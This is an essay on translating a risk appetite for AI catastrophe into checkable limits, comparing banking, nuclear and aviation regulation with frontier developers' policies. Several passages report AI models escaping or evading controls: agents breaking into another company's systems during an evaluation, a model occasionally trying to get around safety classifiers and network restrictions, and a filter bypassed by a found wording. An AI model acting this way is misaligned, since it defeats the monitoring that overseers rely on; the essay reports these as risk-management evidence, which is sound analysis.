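# Turning a Risk Appetite for AI Catastrophe into Operational Limits

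## What is a risk appetite, and what does it mean to turn one into limits?

A risk appetite is the total amount and kinds of risk that a company's board is willing to accept in pursuit of its aims. Banks write theirs down because financial supervisors expect them to, and many companies outside finance also write theirs down. Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now publish safety policies with a similar purpose, which describe how they will manage the risk of a catastrophe while building more powerful models. An appetite affects what such a company does only if someone translates it into operational limits, which are conditions that a team can check and must stay within, with a stated consequence for crossing them.

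The board of an AI company might adopt the statement "we accept no more than a low risk of causing a catastrophe." Real commitments have come close to this. In the May 14 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". It has since replaced that text. In version 3.4 of the policy (2026), effective July 8, Anthropic sets out what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", but says it cannot commit to all of it alone.

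Suppose an engineer at the company has to decide whether the risk from a new model is low enough to release it to customers. In her tests, the model gives useful answers to some questions about dangerous viruses, and a filter catches 98 of every 100 such questions (the figures are invented). The board has not told her whether a catastrophe means fifty deaths or the collapse of a country, or whether "low" applies to this one model or to everything the company runs this year. She also does not know whether she may count the filter, or what should happen if the risk is not low. A colleague with the same test results could reach the opposite decision, and both could claim to have followed the board.

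### Terms from banking

Bank supervisors ran into the same difficulty and agreed on a vocabulary. The definitions in the Financial Stability Board's *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) are a good starting point. The Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, had found in 2011 that few institutions had a risk appetite framework that both they and their supervisors could act on and measure. It defines four terms that matter here:

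- Risk capacity is the most risk an institution can take with its present resources before it breaches a constraint. The constraints include capital and liquidity rules, and also obligations to depositors, shareholders, customers and other stakeholders.
- Risk appetite is the level and types of risk the institution is willing to take, within that capacity, to carry out its strategy.
- Risk limits are quantitative measures, based on forward-looking assumptions, that divide the appetite among business lines, legal entities and categories of risk.
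- A risk profile is an assessment of the risks the institution carries at one point in time, both before and, where appropriate, after counting the measures that reduce them.

Suppose a bank could lose $10 billion before it broke its capital rules. That is its risk capacity. If it chooses to risk $6 billion, that is its risk appetite, and if it allows one trading desk $500 million of that, the $500 million is a limit. If the desk currently stands to lose $350 million, that amount is the desk's part of the bank's risk profile.

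The Financial Stability Board wants limits that people can measure and monitor regularly, and that are not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". If a risk is hard to quantify, it still asks for a limit that staff can assess qualitatively. It also wants the risk appetite statement to combine qualitative language with quantitative measures that managers can translate into limits at lower levels of the organization.

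The Financial Stability Board deliberately left "tolerance" off the list because authors use "risk appetite", "risk tolerance" and "risk limits" with slightly different meanings. It kept only "appetite" and "limits". Other bodies use all three terms. The *Risk Appetite Explained Guide* from Airmic, a British association for people who manage risk and buy insurance, defines a tolerance as the maximum an organisation will take of each relevant risk. This definition is useful for catastrophes because a company may face several very different ones. So a risk tolerance here is the most risk a company accepts for one named harm, ideally stated as a severity and a probability over a period. Airmic gives "We have a low appetite for risk" as an example of a high-level statement, and advises organisations to break such statements down into specific tolerances and limits.

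### The cascade in five steps

The cascade is the process of translating an appetite into tolerances and then into operational limits. A ferry company, invented along with all its numbers, provides a simple illustration.

1. The board states its appetite. It accepts no more than a low risk of passengers dying on its ships.
2. The board sets a tolerance for each harm. For an accident that kills ten or more people, it accepts a chance of 1 in 10,000 per year across the fleet, which is the same as 100 in a million. Single deaths and injuries get tolerances of their own.
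3. Managers allocate the tolerance to threat pathways, meaning the specific chains of events that could end in the harm, and to activities. Fire gets 40 of the 100 in a million, collision and grounding get 40, and capsizing gets 20. The company runs one sheltered route and one across open sea, and the open-sea route gets 15 of the 20.
4. Engineers turn each allocation into an operational limit. The open-sea route has 1,500 crossings a year, so 15 in a million comes to an average of 1 in 100 million per crossing. No captain can measure that. The company's naval architects calculate, from stability tests and weather records, that the route stays within its share if no ship sails in waves above 3 metres. Forecasts can be wrong by half a metre, so the limit is a forecast of 2.5 metres.
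5. The company fixes the consequence of a breach. Above 2.5 metres the ship stays in port, and the captain has no discretion. If a ship sails anyway, the company suspends the route until the safety director has reported to the board.

The captain needs only the wave height and the rule that goes with it, and he can check both in a minute without having to decide what "low" means. The board had to decide that, because no calculation leads from "low" to 1 in 10,000. Another board could have chosen 1 in 1,000 and also called it "low".

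Below the tolerance, the cascade depends on the architects' model of how ships capsize. The accident record will not test that model soon, since a company with exactly this risk would expect to wait 10,000 years for one such accident. The division into shares can also mislead, because fire and capsizing are not separate problems. An engine fire may leave a ship without power in waves that it would otherwise have ridden out. The Financial Stability Board asks institutions to consider such interactions when they set limits.

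The steps also work in reverse. If managers raise the wave limit to 3.5 metres because cancelled sailings cost too much, the architects can calculate the new chance of capsizing and the board can see that it has accepted more risk. Without the intermediate steps, the same change would look like a scheduling decision. Working backwards is often the only option when a company publishes its limits but not the tolerance behind them.

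### The same terms at an AI company

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its models pass through stages, and a limit could apply at each change of stage. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) describes three stages: research, in which the company trains and tests models inside isolated computing environments called sandboxes; internal deployment, in which employees use them for practical work; and external deployment to the public. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model advances. A go/no-go criterion is a condition that the developer must meet before training, internal use or release may proceed. Work already under way also needs a stop condition, an event or measurement that requires a halt. Both are operational limits, like the ferry's wave height.

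A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. One threshold in Anthropic's policy covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from "Critical" capability, which could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. These thresholds describe what a model can do, but don't specify how probable a disaster is. Deciding whether a model has reached one still takes judgement. Anthropic counts its threshold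 for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain.

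Safeguards are measures that lower the chance that a model causes harm. For weapons, Anthropic lists classifiers that guard against dangerous use, access controls for trusted users, payments to outsiders who find ways around the defences, and security against theft of the model. OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others may still prevent or limit the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI concluded that it should not depend on sandboxes alone, and it now also holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. An engineer can check whether a training cluster is connected to the internet, so this rule is far closer to a wave height than to the board's sentence.

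A developer should compare its tolerance with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders uses separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to assess the residual risk, then advises the leadership. OpenAI's test is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a stated tolerance would define "sufficiently". Anthropic also reports its conclusions in words rather than numbers. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) to be "low", and considers it "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment.

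Residual risk can be low even when a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a threshold is meant to prompt staff to look harder or add protection, not to measure residual risk.

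### What counts as a catastrophe

A risk tolerance must specify a severity as well as a probability, and developers and lawmakers set that severity at very different levels. Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, to refer to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no general figure for severity, but for one threshold, on novel chemical and biological weapons, it specifies events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19.

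OpenAI uses the term "severe harm", which its April 2025 framework document defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The announcement of the framework gives no number for severe harm but lists the criteria for the risks OpenAI tracks, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the definition of severe harm may change.

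California's legislature set a much lower threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. Anthropic addresses such statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

An AI-assisted attack that killed 300 people could therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall below OpenAI's threshold and well below Anthropic's. The choice of threshold also affects how strict a given probability is. Every event that kills thousands also kills more than 50, so, other differences in wording aside, the chance of crossing California's threshold in a given year is at least as great as the chance of crossing OpenAI's. If two boards each accepted "1 in 1,000 per year", the one using California's definition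 would have set the stricter tolerance.

### Who bears the loss

A bank's board can start from the shareholders' capital in its accounts. Supervisors decide how much capital the bank must hold to absorb losses, and this capacity limits its risk appetite. Some losses can still fall on others. The Financial Stability Board wrote its principles as part of an effort to reduce moral hazard at the largest institutions, meaning their temptation to take more risk because others would pay if they failed. But a bank's owners lose their own money first, and supervisors can compare the bank's risk with the capital it holds.

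An AI catastrophe has no comparable cushion. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Shareholders can lose only what they invested. Any further losses fall on people who never bought the shares and may never have used the product, and no payment could make up for deaths on the scale of a pandemic.

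A frontier developer's board therefore cannot determine from the company's accounts how much catastrophic risk is too much. The Financial Stability Board's definition of capacity includes obligations to stakeholders, and a developer could extend that idea to the public, but it would then need a way to find out how much risk the public is willing to bear. Its commercial incentives are much easier to identify. In the same filing, EconoTimes reported, Anthropic cautioned that delaying, restricting or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. The company would feel that harm directly, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

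## How do nuclear power and aviation turn an acceptable rate of disaster into design requirements?

In nuclear power and aviation, as in AI, most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. In the older two industries, government regulators decided how much risk those people should bear, starting from risks that people already lived with rather than from what a company could afford to lose. They then had to turn that level of risk into requirements for pumps, valves and flight computers. Counting disasters would have been little help because the acceptable rates were so low. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight hour, a single aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years, on average, before it happened.

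### Nuclear power: from the neighbours to the reactor core

For decades, American regulators put no number on acceptable risk. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 without defining it, and engineers designed plants to withstand a set of hypothetical accidents, using pessimistic assumptions. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from August 2025, nobody had a method for calculating the risk of a light-water reactor, the common type, until 1975. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain its approach to safety more clearly. It adopted trial goals in 1983 and final ones in 1986. The cascade that grew out of them has five levels:

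1. People near a plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health".
2. The NRC measures this against 0.1% of the risks people already face. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.
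3. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020 expresses these objectives as 1 in 2 million per year for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 per year for fatal cancer. The figures imply background risks of about 1 in 2,000 for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.
4. A large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before the neighbours can evacuate, should happen less than once in 100,000 reactor-years (years of operating one reactor).
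5. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, should fail in no more than one in ten such accidents.

Analysts connect the levels with a probabilistic risk assessment. They start from an event such as a burst pipe, follow the combinations of failures that could damage the core, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, multiplied by a 1 in 10 chance of containment failure, gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release. This is a slight overestimate, since some containments would fail only after an evacuation. To meet the objective for prompt deaths of 1 in 2 million, a neighbour's chance of dying in such a release can be at most 1 in 20. That 1 in 20 is calculated from the other figures, whereas NRC staff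 used existing risk assessments to estimate how rare a large early release had to be for a plant to meet the objective. Dividing the cancer objective by the chance of core damage gives 1 in 50, the highest chance of a fatal cancer after core damage that still meets that objective.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the lower targets as "surrogate" objectives for light-water reactors, meaning that they stand in for the health objectives. A reactor with a different kind of barrier might need different surrogates.

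The levels did not fit together at first. In 1986 the NRC proposed that a "large release" of any kind should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1987 its expert advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, placed this guideline above the core and containment targets in the cascade, although those targets together allow a release ten times as often. NRC staff spent years trying to define a large release, but concluded in 1993 that any definition, at that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives. The NRC then ended the effort. Adopting this intermediate limit would have lowered the accepted risk without anyone deciding to lower it.

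None of these numbers is a legal limit. NRC records show that the commissioners decided in 1990 that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In 2000 the NRC told its staff to write into the policy that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. These records contradict Behrens and Özcan, who write in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the NRC requires operators to demonstrate a risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 and of large releases below 1 in a million.

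Plants must comply with the NRC's rules rather than directly with its goals. The NRC (1995) described its general approach as deterministic, meaning that it considers a set of challenges to safety and determines how to deal with each. The advisory committee wanted the agency to use the goals to judge whether the rules as a whole were strict enough. Still, if a plant's calculated core damage frequency is above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects any risk-based licence change the operator proposes to reduce that frequency or leave it unchanged. NRC staff also said the goals had influenced the agency's analysis of backfits, which are upgrades to existing plants.

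The health objectives limit the risk to each person regardless of how many people are at risk, so a plant beside a city faces the same limits as one beside a village. In 1980 the advisory committee proposed limits on total deaths, with extra weight for accidents that kill many people at once, but the final policy has no numerical limit on total deaths or contaminated land. In 1997 NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major harm, but in 2000 they advised against a separate goal for it, partly because their tools for predicting it were weak.

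### Aviation: how certifiers arrived at one in a billion

US regulations require a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, defines that phrase numerically in its guidance. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the number to the 1960s, when the British aviation authority was writing standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

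The British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them, which gave systems an allowance of one accident per 10 million hours. To check a design against that total, engineers would have had to analyse every hazard on the aircraft and add up the results, and the authority found this impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share:

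1 in 1 million × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

The assumption lets an engineer work on the flight controls without knowing what a colleague has calculated for the brakes. But the total depends on the number of failure conditions, and 100 was a working assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at its limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, the rate the authority had originally attributed to all causes.

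Even with 100 conditions, the allowed risk adds up. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. A single condition with a probability of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 9% chance of occurring in that fleet, but 100 such conditions would produce about nine accidents. The FAA says that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate. It keeps them because service experience has shown that they give acceptable safety when manufacturers combine them with its other rules. That record now supports the one-in-a-billion limit more than the original derivation does.

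The FAA also sets limits for less serious failures, so that the permitted probability falls as severity rises.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
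| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

These limits are orders of magnitude because records of component failures are rarely precise. For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may accept a calculated probability up to three times the limit.

An acceptable rate of disaster can determine even a mechanic's schedule. Suppose a catastrophe requires two faults: a backup valve jams unnoticed, and then the main valve fails. The manufacturer must first show that it cannot practicably design this weakness out. After that, the design meets the FAA's limits if the chance that the backup has already jammed is at most 1 in 1,000 and the main valve fails at most once in a million flight hours. Together, these limit the catastrophe to one in a billion flight hours. If the backup jams twice in a million hours (an invented rate), mechanics must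 check it every 500 hours, because the chance of a jam reaches 1 in 1,000 over that time. The FAA can make this check a compulsory part of the aircraft's certification, and the mechanic needs to know only the interval.

### Software and human error

These calculations suit parts that wear out or break at a rate engineers can measure. Software does not wear out, but a programming mistake is there from the first flight and causes trouble whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. A second computer running the same program will make the same mistake.

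Engineers cannot test every state of a complex system either, so the FAA lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors. Engineers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the effects of a malfunction could be, the more rigorous this work must be. For software, the FAA accepts the industry standard DO-178, which has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and level E is for software with no effect on safety, such as a program that plays films to passengers.

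Level A describes how thoroughly engineers specified and checked a program, and nobody converts it into a failure rate. The method depends on the belief that more thorough work leaves fewer dangerous errors. That belief is plausible but hard to test separately, because aircraft safety records also reflect everything else that manufacturers and airlines do.

The FAA does not think it feasible to calculate how often pilots or mechanics will make mistakes. If a design depends on the crew noticing a warning and acting on it, the manufacturer has to verify that they will notice it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. Otherwise, the manufacturer must change the task or the system.

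### Causes that the calculations miss

The main criticism of these calculations is that they cover only the accidents analysts have thought of. The NRC's own advisers made this point in 1987, listing poor data, imperfect understanding of the physics and "inevitable incompleteness in analysis" among the limits of risk assessment. They also complained that the methods mainly described a plant's design and took little account of how well people ran it, and they asked for a separate target for operations. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but said nobody could quantify it in the same way.

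Another problem is that failures can share a cause. Suppose two power supplies each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if the units sit side by side and a fire has a 1 in 10 million chance per hour of destroying both, the chance of losing both is about a thousand times higher. The FAA's examples of common causes include local fires, sensors that feed several systems, and mistakes in design or maintenance.

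Regulators answer these criticisms with defence in depth, which means using several different layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one layer or estimate. The NRC requires nuclear plants to have measures to prevent accidents and limit their consequences. It also favours sites away from large populations and requires emergency plans.

Defence in depth also explains the separate targets for the core and the containment. If the only target were 1 in 100,000 for large releases, an operator could justify omitting the containment by calculating that core damage was equally rare. The NRC's advisers wanted separate targets because they doubted anyone could show with high confidence that core damage was much rarer than 1 in 10,000, given possible earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. If an operator calculated the risk of core damage as 1 in 10,000 and the true risk was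 ten times higher, a containment that held nine times in ten would still keep large releases to 1 in 10,000.

The FAA requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and to make sure that the failure does not cause a catastrophe. If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. It also rejects a calculated probability below one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

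Layers of protection work well against errors in a single estimate, but less well against causes that nobody foresaw. One unforeseen event could defeat several layers, and nobody can calculate how much protection an extra layer gives against such an event.

### Which of these conditions do AI developers meet?

Both methods depend on a causal model of how small failures lead to deaths, data on how often parts fail, margins for what the model omits, and a regulator independent of the company. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

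Causal models of AI risk are at an early stage. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggested that developers map how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and use the map to find the capability level at which risk becomes unacceptable. They noted that American nuclear regulators use risk thresholds in a similar way, to decide which safety measures are adequate. But they considered estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and advised companies to use them to inform decisions, not determine them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still gave its conclusions in words rather than numbers.

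Failure data are harder to obtain for AI because some of the most serious threat pathways begin with a person who wants to cause harm. The FAA leaves sabotage out of the external events that manufacturers must analyse. A valve that fails 2% of the time will probably go on failing at about that rate. The engineer's filter missed 2 of every 100 dangerous questions in testing, but an attacker who finds a wording that gets past it can use that wording every time. The test result is useful, but a developer cannot put it into a cascade as though it were a valve's failure rate.

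Developers have begun to build defence in depth, such as OpenAI's layered safeguards. To meet the FAA's standard, a developer would also have to show that its layers fail independently. This could be difficult if it uses one AI model to monitor another trained in a similar way, since both might have the same blind spot. For new systems without adequate data, the FAA asks for extra caution in the analysis or the design, which manufacturers can relax as evidence from service accumulates. A developer could do the same by releasing a model to a few users first, although even a single catastrophe during that period would be unacceptable.

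Current developer policies most closely resemble aviation's treatment of software. A capability threshold acts like a severity class. The more harm a model could enable, the stronger the safeguards it needs, and nobody has to calculate a failure rate. However, aircraft engineers check software against written requirements, while AI developers have no complete list of what a trained model should do in every situation.

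The largest gap is that no regulator sets the acceptable level of risk for AI. Behrens and Özcan found that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, companies must prove that their products meet the standard, and inspectors check them repeatedly. In AI they found mainly self-governance and voluntary commitments. California's SB 53 has since defined a severity of harm, but not an acceptable probability of it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable, and encourage companies to experiment with their own thresholds in the meantime.

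## Should the accepted risk be stated as zero, as "low" or as a number?

No regulator sets an acceptable level of risk, so the board of an AI developer has to choose its own wording. It could declare zero tolerance for catastrophe, accept a "low" risk, or accept a risk up to a stated probability. Staff will derive their limits from that wording, so it affects which models the company releases.

Suppose the engineer who tested her company's model on virus questions must now recommend for or against its release. The harm that worries the board is an attack that kills thousands of people. Her colleagues estimate that releasing the model with its filter would add a 1 in 50,000 chance of such an attack over the next year, although they think the true figure could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 5,000. Testers have also found a wording that gets past the filter. (All these details are invented.)

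### Zero tolerance

Taken literally, zero tolerance rules out the release even if the estimated risk were 1 in a trillion. It also rules out keeping the finished model on a server, since someone might steal it. A company necessarily accepts some risk when it decides to train or release a model (Koessler et al.), so a board that meant zero literally would have to close the business.

Reading zero literally also discourages measurement. A sensitive test may find a small increase in dangerous ability in almost any new model, so the easiest way to comply is to use a less sensitive test. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) guard against this in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Their view that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk sounds like zero tolerance, but they don't want developers to count every detectable or statistically significant increase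 as intolerable. They suggest treating small increases as a reason to test more widely.

When companies declare zero tolerance, they usually mean that they will act on every breach they discover. A bank that declares zero tolerance for bribery knows that one of its thousands of employees will probably take a bribe some day. Read as a rule of conduct, zero tolerance gives staff two conditions they can check. The engineer can't recommend release until the team has blocked the wording that testers found. If someone finds another after release, the company must block it within a fixed time or withdraw the model.

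This rule applies only to breaches that somebody has found, so a company could comply by not looking hard for them. It needs a second rule that sets how much testing the company must do. Even then, once the team has blocked the known wording, the engineer still has to decide, without guidance from the rule, whether a 1 in 50,000 chance of an attack is acceptable.

It can also be hard to say when a breach has been dealt with. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports that monitoring of internal use caught occasional attempts by the model to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. These occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean almost 100 in every million. A developer can confirm that it has closed a gap in a network, but if the fault is a tendency in the model,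 retraining may only make it rarer, and the board would have to decide what rate to accept.

### How low is "low"?

If the board accepts a "low" risk, one director may think a 1 in 50,000 chance qualifies, while another thinks of thousands of deaths and disagrees. American intelligence analysts had the same problem in 1951, when they wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the group, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. When he later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

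Publishing a scale that defines each term helps less than one might expect. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested how people read sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns a range of probabilities to each of its terms for likelihood. Readers tended to give figures closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, even with its conversion table in front of them. They did better when the sentence included the numbers beside the words.

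The official scales also differ. American intelligence agencies use "very unlikely" for a chance of 5% to 20%, while the IPCC uses it for anything up to 10%. European medicine leaflets may use "very rare" only for side effects in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients, and aircraft certifiers take "extremely improbable" to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. When Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that it was "very unlikely" to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, an intelligence analyst could have read that as a chance of at least 5%, though Anthropic may have meant far less.

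General-purpose verbal scales are too coarse for catastrophes. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, which includes the engineer's whole range of 1 in a million to 1 in 5,000. A developer that wanted to keep using words would have to define its own terms for separate bands far below 1%.

### Anthropic's ratings in 2026

Anthropic rates its models' "alignment risk", roughly the risk that a misaligned model does serious damage. It rated Claude Opus 5 "very low" in July 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, "low". That looks like an increase, but without a scale nobody outside the company can tell whether the risk rose by half or a hundredfold.

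The risk had already been rising while the rating stayed "very low". Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 30, rates the risk very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar rating for that model, very low but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. He argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the true risk keeps growing, and that the absence of a disaster so far is only modest evidence against this. His argument doesn't establish how fast the risk is growing, but it identifies a weakness of verbal ratings, since risk can rise a long way before anyone has to change the word.

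Readers can't tell from the words "low" and "very low" how much two risk estimates differ. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described the alignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the detailed section. On June 25, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". If the card had given numbers, for example 1 in 1,000 in the summary and 1 in 100,000 in the detailed section, readers could have seen how much the mistake mattered.

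Ratings for different dangers are also hard to compare. Anthropic considers the catastrophic risk from Opus 5 helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible", given its safeguards. This danger and the one covered by the alignment rating for Opus 5.5 are about equally serious if "low" means the same thing in both ratings, but if it doesn't, Anthropic may be putting its safety effort in the wrong place.

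The Opus 5 card describes a process in which evaluations feed into a system card for each model and a periodic Risk Report on all of them. The description names no rating at which a release must stop. The closest thing to a limit is the phrase "reliably low" in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, but that is a standard for the whole industry. Both "very low" and "low" would seem to meet it. A rating of "moderate" presumably would not, though it is unclear whether that would have stopped the release. Anthropic did hold back one model in 2026, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to partners working on defensive cybersecurity, but it did so because of the model's hacking abilities rather than a policy requirement.

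A verbal limit can be stricter than this. The Financial Stability Board wants checkable limits even on risks that banks can't quantify, such as damage to their reputation, and also asks for boundaries or indicators that let a bank monitor those risks. Raman and colleagues propose a useful test of whether a limit is specific enough: several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict.

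A developer could meet that test by attaching conditions to the word "low". For example, it might call alignment risk "low" only if an outside evaluator has seen the evidence and agrees, monitoring has found no serious incident that staff can't explain, and, in tests, the model has failed to hide a forbidden task from its monitors. If any condition fails, the rating becomes "moderate" and the developer delays the release. The engineer could check these conditions, but the board still wouldn't know how much risk it had accepted, and the developer could meet all of them while the risk grew.

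### A number

Koessler and colleagues argue for stating a risk tolerance, which they call a risk threshold. In their example, a company that releases a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon by following the system's instructions, whether or not anyone writes that figure down.

They see several advantages in writing down a threshold beforehand. A company has strong incentives to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and the threshold makes that harder. It also connects the estimate to a decision, so that staff don't produce a figure everyone ignores. If the company measures different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can compare them and direct its safety work accordingly. A threshold also leaves engineers free to find the cheapest or most effective safeguards that meet it.

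A numerical limit on risk needs careful wording. Koessler and colleagues want increases in risk stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Their own example of a 0.01% increase could still confuse a reader, because it means 1 in 10,000 if it refers to percentage points but 1 in a million if it means 0.01% of an existing 1% risk.

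Now suppose the engineer's board accepts a chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that this model leads to an attack killing thousands. Her colleagues' best estimate is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of that limit, but their highest plausible figure is 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. The board has to say which figure she should use. Raman and colleagues describe the same choice for studies of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. A developer can require either the average result or the upper end of the confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) to stay below the threshold. If the interval overlaps the threshold, they recommend further work with a larger sample.

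Under the stricter rule, the engineer must recommend against release for now. But she can also say that stronger safeguards or better evidence would change her recommendation if they brought the highest plausible figure below 1 in 10,000. She couldn't have worked this out if the accepted risk had been stated as "zero" or "low".

### The numbers proposed so far

Few people have suggested probabilities for the accepted risk from AI, and those suggested are mostly illustrations. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends eventually expressing risk tolerances as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Until severity is easier to quantify, it would pair a described scenario with a probability. In its example, the chance that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) helps someone damage critical infrastructure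 must not exceed 10% per year. Developers would translate the tolerance into measurable capability levels and the strength of safeguards each level requires, and would pause development if they couldn't achieve that strength.

Campos and colleagues use the 10% to illustrate what a tolerance looks like and don't defend it as the right level. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%, if each year is independent. It is also unclear from the example whether the 10% covers one developer or all of them. If five developers each posed a 10% annual risk, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be about 41% a year. Campos and colleagues define tolerance as the total risk society will accept from AI systems, which suggests that all developers share one allowance, but then someone would have to divide it among competitors.

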